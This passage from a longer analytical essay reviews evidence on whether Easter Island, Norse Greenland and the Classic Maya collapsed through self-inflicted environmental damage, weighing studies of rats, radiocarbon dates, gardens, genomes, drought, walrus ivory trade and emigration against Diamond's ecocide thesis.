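Polynesian settlers brought the Pacific rat with them. *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025), by two anthropologists who have led the challenge to the ecocide thesis, models the rats' effect on the island's palm forest. In the model, the rat population could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years. If the rats ate 95 per cent of the palm seeds, too few would have sprouted to replace the old trees. The forest would then have died out as people cleared it for farmland, even if they cleared it slowly.

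The figure of 11.2 million is a high projection, equal to nearly 700 rats for every hectare of the island. The argument requires only enough rats to eat most of the seeds of a tree that takes half a century to fruit. Hunt and Lipo also found that rat bones from excavations at Anakena, a beach on the north coast, became 93 per cent less common over time. This is evidence against the claim, made in some versions of the story, that hungry islanders turned to rats after other food ran out.

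Critics of the rat theory, whom Hunt and Lipo were answering, think people did nearly all the damage. Diamond, who has defended the larger human role, has pointed out that the same rats lived on many other Pacific islands that kept their forests. In 2004 he and the archaeologist Barry Rolett compared dozens of Pacific islands and found that those with cool, dry climates and old, poor soils tended to lose the most forest. Easter Island had nearly every disadvantage on their list. Diamond's argument is a fair reply to anyone who blames the rats alone, but it is weaker against Hunt and Lipo, who argue that the damage came from rats and clearing combined. A slow-growing palm would have been especially vulnerable to both.

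Whether land clearing or rats did more to destroy the forest hardly matters for premise 2, because the settlers both cleared the land and brought the rats. But it does affect whether the islanders could have prevented the loss. On Diamond's account, they could have saved themselves if they had stopped cutting down trees. If rats were eating nearly all the seeds, the forest might have been doomed within a few generations of the first landing, whatever anyone later decided.

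### What the radiocarbon dates show

The case for a collapse has serious defenders, and *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) makes the most detailed recent version of it. The paper estimates how the population changed from radiocarbon dates, using a method that assumes more people leave behind more charcoal, bone and other rubbish that archaeologists can date. Each date is a spread of possible years, and adding up the spreads gives a curve that should rise and fall with the population.

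Lima and colleagues combined 244 dates from 95 sites into a curve of estimated population and found two declines before Europeans arrived, one from 1430 to 1550 and another from 1640 to 1700. A simple model in which the population grows until it reaches a fixed limit accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the curve. When they let the limit change with the amount of palm pollen in lake mud, or with an index of the Pacific climate, the figure rose to 90 per cent. They concluded that a drying climate and growing demand for farmland had together lowered the number of people the island could feed.

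This would be a population decline with a partly human cause, but it doesn't quite fit the ecocide thesis. The earlier and clearer decline ended before the 1600s, when the crash is supposed to have happened. Lima and colleagues also regarded deforestation as a result of the demand for farmland, not as a cause of collapse in itself, and described the islanders as resilient.

A year later DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argued that the declines were an illusion. The amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert measurements into calendar years. Where that curve is steep, a common way of adjusting the dates creates a false spike when they are added together. The curve for the southern hemisphere is steep from about 1375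 to 1500, when Lima and colleagues saw the population peak and start to fall. Lima and colleagues had smoothed their population curve over 100 years to deal with such distortions, but DiNapoli and colleagues thought Lima's team had still treated it as a more direct record of population than it was.

DiNapoli and colleagues simulated many possible population histories and generated a fake set of radiocarbon dates from each, with the same errors that real dates have. They then kept the 1,000 histories whose fake dates best matched the real ones, which were 201 dates from 47 archaeological deposits. They did this for four models of population growth, in which growth was affected by palm cover, climate, both or neither.

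In all four models, the population grew steadily until Europeans arrived. The estimated effects of palm cover and climate were close to zero, and the fluctuations in the observed curve were no larger than chance and calibration would produce.

DiNapoli and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few dates to tell the four models apart, so they couldn't say whether forest loss had no effect or one too small to detect. All four models also assume growth towards a limit. Palm loss or drought could lower the modelled population, but the models have no separate way to represent a sudden war. A crash doesn't seem necessary to explain the dates, but there may be too few of them to rule out a modest decline.

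Other dating evidence is also open to argument. Stevenson and colleagues estimated the ages of 428 pieces of obsidian, a volcanic glass, from six parts of the island. DiNapoli and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that the island had no general collapse before contact. Lima and colleagues cite it as evidence that farming slowed from about 1380 to 1430 and again after about 1660. Both findings can be right, since people may abandon fields in one district without the whole island emptying.

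### How many people the gardens could feed

Another test of the thesis is whether the island could ever have fed 15,000 people. Its soils are poor and its ground drains quickly, so the islanders spread broken rock over their fields or mixed it into the soil, which kept moisture in and slowly released minerals. They grew sweet potatoes and other crops in these rock gardens. An earlier satellite survey had estimated that the gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, and other researchers had used the survey to argue that the island might have supported more than 16,000 people.

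In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues repeated the survey with better images. They used short-wave infrared light, which helps distinguish moist soil from dry and one kind of rock from another, and trained a computer model on gardens they had identified on foot. The model classified about 82 per cent of test samples correctly. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of garden, and calculated that it could have fed at most 3,901 people on sweet potatoes. Their average estimate was about 2,000 people, which they raised to 3,000 to allow for fish and other crops. The higher figure matches the population Europeans reported.

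The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation appears to contain a unit error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population estimates use 760. With 76 hectares and the same yields, the gardens would have fed about 70 to 390 people. The smaller area seems to be the intended one, since Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui* gives it as 185 acres, or about 75 hectares.

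Visitors saw far more than 390 people on the island, so if the survey is right, the islanders must have got most of their food from somewhere other than the rock gardens Davis and colleagues mapped. In that case, the area of those gardens can't show how large the population might have been. If the true area were 7.6 square kilometres, the population figures would stand, but the survey would match the earlier one it was meant to correct.

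According to Archaeology Magazine, critics say the survey missed many known gardens, including some on the slopes of a large volcano, and ignored other kinds of farming. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that modern building and ploughing may have destroyed some gardens and that the surviving ones weren't all in use at once. The survey can't establish a ceiling of 3,901 people, but it gives some reason to doubt the highest estimates, since those relied on a map that had mistaken roads and lava flows for gardens.

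The studies of the dates, the gardens and the rats also aren't fully independent of one another, because Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo worked on all three and Robert DiNapoli worked on two.

### Fifteen genomes

The best evidence against a crash comes from the genomes of 15 islanders, sequenced by Moreno-Mayar and colleagues. Collectors had taken the islanders' remains to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. Most of them probably lived after 1722, but none had detectable European ancestry, and all were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s. They therefore descended from the islanders who survived the 1600s.

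A population crash leaves a lasting mark on DNA. If only a few people survive, everyone born later inherits chromosomes from the same few ancestors. Certain genetic variants then keep occurring together, because the survivors carried them in only a few combinations. People also inherit more identical stretches of DNA from both parents, because their parents are distantly related.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues estimated the population's effective size over the previous 100 generations from the first of these marks, the tendency of variants to occur together. Effective size measures how much genetic diversity a population can maintain. It is usually smaller than the number of people alive, and the two do not necessarily change together. The estimate was lowest about 800 years before these people were born and then rose steadily, with no dip in the 1600s.

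Since different histories can produce similar curves, they also simulated genomes under many possible histories. Each had a drop in population when the island was first settled, and most had a later drop to represent the supposed collapse. They varied the date and severity of both drops, then compared the simulated curves with the real one. The history that fitted best had no later drop. Histories in which the later drop left 10 to 50 per cent of the population alive fitted badly, and by a statistical test, the odds of so large a difference arising by chance were less than 1 in 100,000.

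They repeated the comparison using the total length of the identical stretches in each person's genome. This measure was less sensitive and ruled out only crashes that left about 20 per cent or less of the population.

The usual ecocide thesis, in which 10 to 20 per cent of the islanders survived, fails on both measures. A crash that left a quarter of them alive, at the mild end of Diamond's range, fails only on the first. A decline that left 60 or 70 per cent alive is compatible with both, so the absence of a collapse doesn't rule out a disaster comparable in scale to the Black Death in Europe. In the simulated histories, growth resumed after each drop, which makes them a better test of a sudden catastrophe than of a long, slow decline.

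Even a sample of fifteen people carries a lot of information about the population that produced it, because each genome is a patchwork from a large number of ancestors. The genomes also fitted badly with growth in effective population size of more than 0.3 per cent a year after settlement. If the number of people grew at roughly the same rate, the population did not boom to 15,000 either.

Genetic evidence of contact with the Americas also bears on Diamond's comparison between the island and the Earth. About 10 per cent of the islanders' ancestry was Native American, from contact that Moreno-Mayar and colleagues dated to between about 1250 and 1430. So the islanders, or people closely connected with them, were in touch with the Americas early in their history. They probably lost the ability to make such contact when they ran out of large trees for canoes. Their isolation was therefore partly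 a result of the deforestation, and was one of the more serious harms they suffered from it.

### A drought and a change of religion

Evidence from genes and gardens does not directly measure a loss of political and social complexity, because a society could lose its government without losing its population. The island did undergo an important change before 1722, which began at about the same time as a long drought.

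*Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs past rainfall from leaf wax preserved in the mud of a wetland and a crater lake. Hydrogen has a light and a heavy form, and plants build both from rainwater into their wax. On Easter Island, the large storms that bring most of the rain carry less of the heavy form. At both sites, the wax has a larger share of heavy hydrogen from about 1550, which suggests there were fewer of these storms.

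Stein and colleagues used modern weather records to convert this into rainfall. They estimated that the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year from about 1550 to 1720 than in the previous three and a half centuries. It receives about 1,100 millimetres a year today, and a shortfall of about 370 millimetres between 2010 and 2017 helped dry out one of its crater lakes. The exact size of the earlier drop is uncertain, because rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in the modern hydrogen measurements. But chemical evidence from the same wetland, reported in Rull (2024), also supports a drought, indicating dry conditions between 1520 and 1710.

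The islanders' way of life changed over the same period. Their clans had ranked people by descent from the first settlers, and the statues represented deified ancestors. From the late 1500s or early 1600s, the islanders built fewer of the stone platforms on which statues stood. Under a new system, the birdman cult, men could win chiefly power through a ritual athletic contest. The religious centre moved from the statue quarry to Rano Kao, a crater with a more reliable lake.

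Lima and colleagues describe the new order as politically simpler and needing fewer resources to maintain. If so, the islanders may have lost some complexity, but replacing hereditary rank with a contest and moving the holy place doesn't clearly amount to collapse. The change was also slow. Estimates of building activity suggest that work on the platforms peaked between 1350 and 1450 and then declined over two centuries or more. According to Brander and Taylor's own summary of the voyagers' reports, the islanders still worshipped statues when the Dutch arrived in 1722. Many statues were standing then, and most had fallen by the time Captain Cook came in 1774.

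There is less evidence of war than the thesis implies. Brander and Taylor cited the appearance in about 1500 of the mataa, a stemmed obsidian blade they thought was almost certainly a weapon. Lipo and colleagues later measured the shapes of several hundred and concluded that most would have been poor stabbing weapons and were probably everyday tools. The Dutch saw no obvious signs of warfare in 1722, though they stayed only a day.

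Defenders of a collapse could cite the drought as a possible natural cause, but it doesn't fit their dates well. Lima and colleagues placed the main decline between 1430 and 1550. The leaf wax indicates that the drought only began in about 1550, and that the years around 1470 were the wettest in the record from Rano Kao. Lima and colleagues also used a climate pattern as a guide to rainfall, but Stein and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether that pattern affects the island's rainfall at all.

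Stein and colleagues think water shortages could explain why people moved and why their religion changed, even if there was no war or crash. In an interview for Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island* (2025), Redmond Stein said that it was still unclear how less rain would have made life harder, and that their hypothesis did not make deforestation unimportant. Bare ground loses soil and water faster than forest does, so deforestation and water shortages may well have made each other worse.

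### The crash that outsiders caused

In 1862 about 3,000 people lived on Easter Island. That year and the next, Peruvian slave traders seized about a third of them, including the paramount chief and many of those who could read the island's script, rongorongo. Many of the captives died of smallpox. After international protests, the traders sent home a few survivors, who unknowingly brought the disease with them. It killed most of the islanders who had escaped the raids, and others later left with missionaries. By 1877 only about 110 people remained.

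The island lost more than 95 per cent of its population in fifteen years, a worse loss than any in the ecocide thesis. This was a collapse in the full sense, because the islanders also lost their leaders and the knowledge of their script, rongorongo, which nobody has since been able to read with confidence.

The islanders did not cause the raids and smallpox of the 1860s. Deforestation may have made it harder for them to flee by sea, but raiders and smallpox devastated well-forested places too. Easter Island's collapse in the 1860s was real, but it belongs in a class of societies that more powerful outsiders destroyed. Some people would consider that class more relevant to AI, but it is not the class in premise 1.

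### Failure, managed hazard or neither

Lipo told Binghamton University that on Easter Island "the modification of the environment wasn't a human disaster." Researchers can establish deforestation from pollen and charcoal, but showing that a society collapsed requires separate evidence about its people and institutions. For decades, many writers treated proof of deforestation as if it were proof of collapse.

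Environmental damage can occur without a collapse because people adapt. After the palms were gone, the islanders farmed the cleared land, covered fields with rock, and drank fresh groundwater that seeped out at the coast. DiNapoli and colleagues found no evidence that palms had been an important food, and suggested that clearing them may have helped the population grow. That suggestion goes further than the evidence allows, since the islanders also lost timber, canoes and nesting birds, and a stable population is little evidence of how well people lived. But fish and other seafood made up about 35 to 45 per cent of their diet, so they could still get food from the sea after losing their large canoes.

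The islanders neither prevented nor contained the loss of their forest, but if the recent studies are right, they adapted to it without collapsing, which makes it a managed hazard. An optimist who listed it beside the repair of the ozone layer would be stretching that term almost to its limit, because the forest never came back and there is no record of anyone deciding to manage the loss.

One objection to calling Easter Island a success is that losing the forest may never have been a serious enough hazard to belong in the reference class. If the islanders could replace most of what the forest gave them, the case would be neither a failure nor a success. This is hard to judge because nobody knows how much of the early islanders' food came from the forest, or from fishing grounds that only large canoes could reach.

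The other objection is that outsiders destroyed the islanders' society after it had lived without a forest for perhaps a century or two, so we don't know whether deforestation would eventually have ended it. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient in a trial dies in a road accident. They know that the treatment hadn't failed by that date, but not whether it would have failed later. The society's survival of deforestation until the 1860s is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but weaker evidence that its way of life could have lasted.

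On present evidence, Easter Island is more likely to be a damaging hazard that the society managed than a failure, and a reasonable person might leave it out as too uncertain to classify. A smaller decline remains possible, so a later calculation can allow some chance that it was a failure. But nobody can use it as proof that a society once destroyed itself. That would take a well-documented collapse that the society itself caused, and researchers have not found a collapse on Easter Island, even though it is the best-known example.

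## The Norse in Greenland: a settlement that ended for several reasons

Norse Greenland is a stronger candidate for premise 2 than Easter Island in one respect, because nobody doubts that it ended. The Norse farmed there for more than 450 years, built stone churches and paid taxes to Norway, but they were gone by about 1450. Most of the pressures on them came from outside, and they probably didn't cause the settlement's end by ruining their land. Many of the last settlers may have left by ship.

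### Two settlements

The settlers who arrived in about 985 took the best pasture, which lay along sheltered fjords. They lived in two districts. The larger, the Eastern Settlement, was near Greenland's southern tip, and the Western Settlement was several hundred kilometres further up the west coast. In both, people kept cattle, sheep and goats, cut hay for the winter, and hunted seals and caribou. Each summer some of the men went north to hunt walrus, whose tusks they traded for iron and other European goods.

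The Norse population of Greenland was always small. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) estimates that it probably peaked at 1,400 to 2,200 people in about 1300. The paper assumes 300 to 500 original settlers and growth of 0.62 per cent a year, but those figures would produce 2,100 to 3,500 people. *The dahliagram* (Frachetti, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2023) puts the peak at up to 3,000. *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues, 2012) puts the population of the Western Settlement at 600 to 800 at most.

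The Western Settlement failed first. A Norwegian priest who went to Greenland in 1341 reported that no Norse taxpayers remained in the settlement, but he seems to have been wrong or premature. Radiocarbon dates in *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450* (Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier, 2012) show that one person buried there probably died between 1390 and 1428.

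The Eastern Settlement lasted longer, but had less and less contact with Norway. Regular ships stopped coming after the 1370s. The last written record of the Greenlanders is of a wedding in 1408, and the last known voyage between Greenland and Norway was in about 1420.

### Diamond's charges against the Norse

In *Collapse*, Diamond treated climate and the loss of trade as major causes, but he also blamed the Norse themselves. He wrote that they overgrazed thin soils, stripped turf from their pastures to build houses, and spent scarce labour and cargo space on churches and other marks of European life. He also faulted them for refusing to learn from the Inuit, Arctic hunters who spread down the coast from the thirteenth century and lived through the same cold.

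The first charge, environmental damage, is the weakest. The settlers cleared willow and birch scrub, and their animals sped up erosion. But Jackson and colleagues say the erosion was much patchier than many writers suggest and had little effect on the hayfields. They reject Diamond's claim that environmental damage explains the settlement's end.

The Norse also settled Iceland, with the same animals, and did far more harm to the land there. Dugmore and colleagues estimate that some 20,000 square kilometres of Iceland's soil cover have eroded since settlement, about a fifth of the country. Icelandic society survived, and in modern times it has kept more livestock than ever. Iceland also had 10 to 15 times as many people as Greenland, so it could absorb more losses. Even so, Greenland's smaller-scale erosion is unlikely to have ended the settlement by itself.

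The evidence better supports Diamond's claim that the Norse held on to European ways. They kept building churches in the fourteenth century as the climate worsened, and the richest farms still kept cattle, a mark of status. Archaeologists have found no Inuit-style sealskin clothing on Norse sites. The Norse also never adopted the Inuit harpoon or the technique of catching ringed seals at breathing holes in the winter ice, which could have fed them in the hungriest months.

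It is harder to say whether this was stubbornness. Jackson and colleagues point out that Inuit children learned to hunt by playing with miniature harpoons and kayaks, while Norse children had toy farm animals and herded sheep. An adult farmer could not have learned these skills by watching from a distance. Dugmore and colleagues think learning them would have required close cooperation with Inuit hunters, but relations were sometimes violent. Icelandic annals record an attack in 1379 that killed 18 Greenlanders, perhaps 5 per cent of the active hunters.

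Much of this case against Diamond comes from one group of collaborators. Jette Arneborg co-wrote all three papers (Arneborg et al., Dugmore et al. and Jackson et al.), and Andrew Dugmore and Thomas McGovern each co-wrote two. But their evidence on diet comes from measurements of bones, which other researchers can check.

### From the farm to the sea

Food from the sea contains more of the heavy form of carbon, carbon-13, than food from Greenland's land does, and human bone records the difference over 5 to 20 years. Researchers express the amount of carbon-13 as a number called δ13C. Arneborg and colleagues took a value of −19.2 to mean that all of a person's protein came from the land, and −13.4 to mean that it all came from the sea. On a straight scale between the two,

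share of protein from the sea = (δ13C + 19.2) / 5.8

A skeleton with a value of −16.3 therefore belonged to someone who got half their protein from the sea. Most of the skeletons dated before the second half of the thirteenth century fall below that level, and most of the later ones are above it.

Dugmore and colleagues summarise the change as a rise from about 40 to about 80 per cent. Arneborg, Lynnerup and colleagues (2012) write in a companion paper that "some" Greenlanders reached the higher figure in the early 1400s, so it describes the people who ate the most seafood. On the scale above, the nine dated skeletons from before 1100 average about 20 per cent, though a few may belong to people who grew up in Iceland. The 23 from after 1300 average about 60 per cent.

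That is still a large change for a society that Diamond accused of clinging to its habits. Most of the marine food was seal. Diamond suspected a taboo against eating fish because fish bones were so scarce on Norse farms. Dugmore and colleagues instead suggest that the Norse relied on seals for practical reasons. Harp and hooded seals migrated past in spring, when winter stores were running out, whereas sea ice hindered the winter fishing that Icelanders relied on.

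The Norse made up for poor hay harvests by hunting and eating more seals, but they kept the same farming strategy and went on cutting hay. A computer simulation described by Dugmore and colleagues suggests that the Norse were never able to live from farming alone. It estimated food production from the size of barns and pens, and under every realistic assumption the animals produced too little meat and milk to feed the household.

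### Cold, drought and rising water

The traditional explanation for the settlement's end is the Little Ice Age, the colder period that followed medieval warmth. A huge volcanic eruption in 1257 helped start it. Longer winters meant animals needed more hay, shorter summers produced less, and sea ice made travel by boat more dangerous. In the early 1300s the climate also swung between warm and cold extremes far beyond anything the farmers had recently experienced.

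In 2022 Boyang Zhao, Isla Castañeda and others challenged this explanation using mud from a lake beside a former Norse farm in the Eastern Settlement. Chemical traces in the mud showed no substantial change in temperature while the Norse were there. "We were expecting to see this dramatic temperature drop," Castañeda said in Eos' *Evidence of drought provides clues to a Viking mystery*. The team found that the area had instead become steadily drier. Like the researchers who reconstructed Easter Island's drought, they measured heavy hydrogen in leaf wax. In Greenland, the amount of heavy hydrogen in the wax increases when leaves lose more water to evaporation.

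Less rain means less grass. TheScienceBreaker's *Drought may have prompted the Vikings departure from Greenland* notes that a drought in 2008 halved southern Greenland's hay production. The Norse could not import hay to make up the difference, as modern farmers could.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds* replied that several other Greenland records show cooling, and that the team hadn't shown the drying was severe enough to cut grass production much. The drying also peaked in the sixteenth century, after the Norse had gone, which weakens the drought explanation. Because the study's record comes from a single lake, it is evidence that the surrounding valley became drier, but it can't overturn the evidence for cooling elsewhere.

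The sea was rising too. As the southern part of Greenland's ice sheet grew, its gravity pulled seawater towards the coast and its weight pushed the land down. *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023), by Marisa Borreggine and others, uses old glacial deposits and lake cores to estimate how much the ice grew, then calculates the effect on sea level at a resolution of about one kilometre. In the model, the sea rose by up to 3.3 metres while the Norse lived there, moving the shoreline inland by hundreds of metres and flooding 204 square kilometres of land.

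A sea-level rise of 3.3 metres over four and a half centuries is about 7 millimetres a year, slow enough for people to move a boathouse, but flat land for hay was harder to replace. *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) reports Borreggine's statement that three-quarters of the sites ended up within a kilometre of the flooding, but a farm that close could still have kept most of its fields. Rising water probably made farming harder everywhere and impossible in some places.

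### The walrus trade

The Norse had more control over how many walruses they killed, and walrus hunting may fit the label of a self-created hazard better than grazing does. Ivory mattered a great deal to them. In 1327 the Greenland church paid a special crusade tax, mainly in walrus ivory, worth more than the annual tax from about 4,000 Icelandic farms.

*Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* (Star, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) showed how far Europe came to depend on this supply. Traders often shipped tusks still attached to the front of the skull, and workshops threw the bone away. The researchers tested DNA from these pieces for a walrus lineage found only in western Greenland and Canada. They found it in one of seven European specimens from before the 1120s, and in ten of twelve from then until about 1400. The other two could also have come from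 Greenland, because about half of the walruses near the Norse hunting grounds belong to the more widespread lineage. The Greenlanders seem to have supplied nearly the whole western European market.

The Norse went further north to keep up the supply of walrus ivory. In *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024) compared the DNA of 31 traded or discarded pieces with that of 100 walruses from known places. Before 1120, most of the ivory came from stocks near Iceland and the Greenland settlements. Afterwards, much of it came from the North Water, an area of open sea between north-west Greenland and Canada. They estimate that a large ship needed about 30 days to get there and 15 to return, leaving two to four weeks for hunting. A late return meant missing the hay harvest.

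Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues call this a "domino" pattern, in which hunters exhaust one stock and move on to the next. The Norse had already wiped out the local walrus in Iceland. In 2020 James Barrett and others reported, as a further sign of depletion, that the latest skull pieces to reach Europe tended to come from smaller animals, many of them female.

But the evidence that the Greenlanders ran out of walrus is incomplete. The local stock still supplied some ivory in the later period, and some early pieces came from the far north. Thirty-one pieces are also a small sample of several centuries of trade. Some of the northern ivory may have come from trade with the Inuit, in which case its origin is weak evidence of how far Norse hunters had to travel.

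A shortage of walrus is also unlikely to have ended the settlements, because the Greenlanders would have struggled to sell the ivory even if walruses had been plentiful. Demand for it was falling as European carvers turned to elephant tusks and Russian traders offered their own walrus ivory. After 1400, the German merchants who had taken over Norway's North Atlantic trade wanted dried fish in bulk, which Iceland could supply but Greenland could not.

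### Which causes the Norse created

| Pressure | Origin | Evidence that it contributed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Soil erosion | Self-created | Weak: the damage was local, and Iceland survived worse |
| Walrus depletion | Self-created, for European buyers | Moderate: hunting moved north, but some local walrus remained |
| Cooling, sea ice and storms | External | Strong, though one lake shows little cooling |
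| Drying | External | Uncertain: it comes from one lake and its severity is unknown |
| Rising seas | External | Moderate: land was lost, but nobody knows how much food went with it |
| Falling demand for ivory and fewer ships | External | Strong, especially on timing |
| Conflict with the Inuit | Mixed | Weak: a few written reports and little archaeology |
| Reliance on one export and one hunt | Mixed | Strong that it existed, weaker that it was decisive |

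This evidence suggests that the Norse contributed to their own difficulties through erosion and overhunting, but it's hard to argue that they would have been safe otherwise. They might well have lasted if the climate hadn't turned cold and they hadn't lost their trade with Europe.

### Collapse or departure

It is also uncertain whether Norse Greenland collapsed at all. An empty farm looks much the same whether its owners starved or moved to Iceland, and in Greenland the courts and churches disappeared along with the people. To tell a collapse from a departure, archaeologists need to know whether the society broke down while people still depended on it or kept working until they left.

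Frachetti and colleagues write that researchers now widely believe the Greenlanders "simply abandoned" their settlements and returned to Iceland. They give no source for this, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Farms on the outer coast and in the uplands emptied gradually between about 1220 and 1400, while some churches further in thrived. The latest skeletons that Arneborg and colleagues dated, from around 1430 to 1450, come from church sites, which suggests that people were still giving their dead a Christian burial close to the end. A young man whose skull was found in the passage of a farmhouse died in about 1275, too early to have been a last survivor whom nobody was left to bury.

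Modest emigration would have been enough to end the Eastern Settlement. UMass Amherst gives its peak population as about 2,000. If it peaked in about 1380, a net loss of fewer than 30 people a year, about one shipload, would have emptied it by 1450. Iceland had room for them because plague had killed a large part of its population in 1402–1404. The couple who married in Greenland in 1408 later lived in Iceland.

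The main difficulty is transport. Jackson and colleagues say Greenland had no timber suitable for large ocean-going ships, so its people depended on visiting vessels, which had almost stopped coming. But Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues think wealthy farmers owned ships with crews of 15 to 40. No surviving Icelandic record mentions a wave of arrivals from Greenland, although a few families at a time could have gone unrecorded.

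The Western Settlement shows clearer signs of desperation. On one farm, excavators found the butchered bones of hunting dogs in the final layers, and hunters would be unlikely to eat their dogs if they had other food. Dugmore and colleagues think the settlement probably failed because of isolation combined with a shortage of food in late winter. So the smaller settlement may have collapsed in the ordinary sense, while the larger one declined as people left. The leading explanations for the western failure are cold and isolation, which the farmers there did not cause.

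If most of the Greenlanders left, the case has limited value for estimating the odds for a society whose members cannot leave. A family deciding in 1420 whether to sail only had to believe that life would be better in Iceland. Greenland could have remained habitable for generations, so counting its abandonment as a failure may overstate how often such pressures destroy a society. But leaving also saved lives, and the same pressures might have killed people who had nowhere to go, so the case may instead understate the danger. Nobody knows which error is larger. The problem is especially serious for comparisons with a global hazard, which people could not escape by moving.

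### When an adaptation becomes a hazard

Dugmore and colleagues argue that the Greenlanders' success in surviving the fourteenth century left them more exposed in the fifteenth. This is the best remaining reason to include the Norse in the reference class, and it has little to do with damage to the land.

When cold summers reduced the hay, the Norse couldn't hunt many more caribou or local seals without wiping them out. The migrating seals were practically unlimited, so communities put more effort into the spring hunt, and the Eastern Settlement survived for another century. But the hunt took place offshore and probably needed most of the available boats and able-bodied men at once. The hunters also had to haul heavier loads of meat home over long distances, in seas that became stormier after about 1425.

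If the 18 men lost in the attack of 1379 were 5 per cent of the active hunters, there were about 360 hunters in all. A storm that sank ten six-oared boats, each with six or seven men aboard, would have killed nearly a fifth of them.

Other sensible responses had similar drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Norse moved to farms further up the fjords, where the hayfields were better and neighbours could share work, but this took them further from the seals. The Norse also manured their fields, as farmers in Norway did. In Greenland's colder soil, the added organic matter held more water, which froze in winter and delayed the spring thaw, shortening the growing season.

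Jackson and colleagues find the same pattern among the Hohokam farmers of what is now Arizona, whose large network of irrigation canals worked for more than a thousand years. The canals were so well suited to normal river levels that they were vulnerable to abnormal ones. In the late fourteenth century, high water devastated them and people left the region.

This kind of danger is self-created, even though nobody acted recklessly. It is harder to guard against than deforestation because the people who create it can see their policy working. If this happened in Greenland, a society can respond intelligently to one threat and still be vulnerable to the next.

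The weak point is that there is no record of a fatal shock to the seal hunt, and Arneborg and colleagues thought the Greenlanders could live on marine food for as long as it was available. It also isn't clear that they had a safer choice. Without the extra seals, the Eastern Settlement might have failed a century earlier, so the adaptation may have been worth its risks.

A base rate for this mechanism would also have to include successes such as Iceland, which specialised in wool and dried fish. European demand for those goods grew while demand for walrus ivory fell, and neither the Icelanders nor the Greenlanders could have foreseen this when they chose what to sell.

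## The Maya: drought, politics and a partial collapse

The evidence of a collapse is stronger for the southern Maya lowlands than for Easter Island. Between about 750 and 1000, dozens of lowland Maya kingdoms lost their dynasties and most of their people. Researchers still disagree about how much the Maya contributed to the collapse. Severe droughts overlapped with wars between rival kings and with damage to forests, soils and reservoirs, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

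### What ended and what survived

The Classic Maya lived in competing kingdoms, many of them little more than a city and its countryside, under rulers who took the title *k'uhul ajaw*, or holy lord. *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén* (Demarest 2013) describes how these kings held power through lavish public rituals, gifts to their followers and war. The kings also recorded their accessions, marriages and victories on stone monuments, with calendar dates that scholars can convert to the day. The dates stopped when the kings disappeared, so archaeologists can time this political collapse much more precisely than anything that happened on Easter Island.

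In *Development and Disintegration of Maya Political Systems in Response to Climate Change*, Kennett, Breitenbach and colleagues (2012) counted at least 39 centres where rulers dedicated dated monuments between 750 and 775. The number of such centres fell by half between 800 and 825, and by about 900 divine kingship had collapsed.

The people left more slowly, and Kennett and colleagues write that depopulation took centuries. At its peak the region held about 145 people per square kilometre, more than France does today. Dunning, Beach and Luzzadder-Beach (2012), in *Kax and kol*, think much of the southern interior was effectively empty by 900. The forest grew back within one or two centuries, but in most places the people never returned.

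Maya society continued elsewhere. While the southern cities were failing, Uxmal and Chichén Itzá grew into major capitals in the drier north. People lived at Lamanai, on the coastal plain of Belize, from about 1500 BC to AD 1500. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* describes another community that survived the period by farming a river wetland. A Maya kingdom in northern Guatemala held out against Spain until 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

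Dunning and colleagues define a collapse as happening within two or three generations. Individual kingdoms often fell that fast, although the abandonment of whole regions took at least 125 years. Their definition also includes places that kept their people but lost their kings and institutions. By that definition the south clearly collapsed, even though the Maya did not vanish.

Whether to call the collapse partial depends on what counts as one case. If the Maya are one civilisation, they lost their most populous region and kept several others. If each kingdom counts separately, dozens failed completely and some survived, and these cases would dominate a reference class that counts Iceland and Easter Island once each. But the kingdoms traded, intermarried and fought, so the fall of one made the next more likely, and their collapses are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent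 ones.

### Diamond's account and the evidence of drought

In *Collapse*, Diamond gave five connected reasons for the Maya collapse. The population outgrew its farmland. Farmers stripped the hillsides of trees and the soil washed away, as he thought had happened at Copán, a city in what is now western Honduras. Kingdoms fought harder over what was left. The Classic Maya then faced their worst drought yet. Their kings, busy with wars and monuments, did little about any of these problems. Diamond thought earlier droughts had done less harm because people could still move to empty land, but by the 800s none remained.

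Four of his five reasons are things the Maya did. The fifth is drought, and most of the evidence since he wrote has been about drought.

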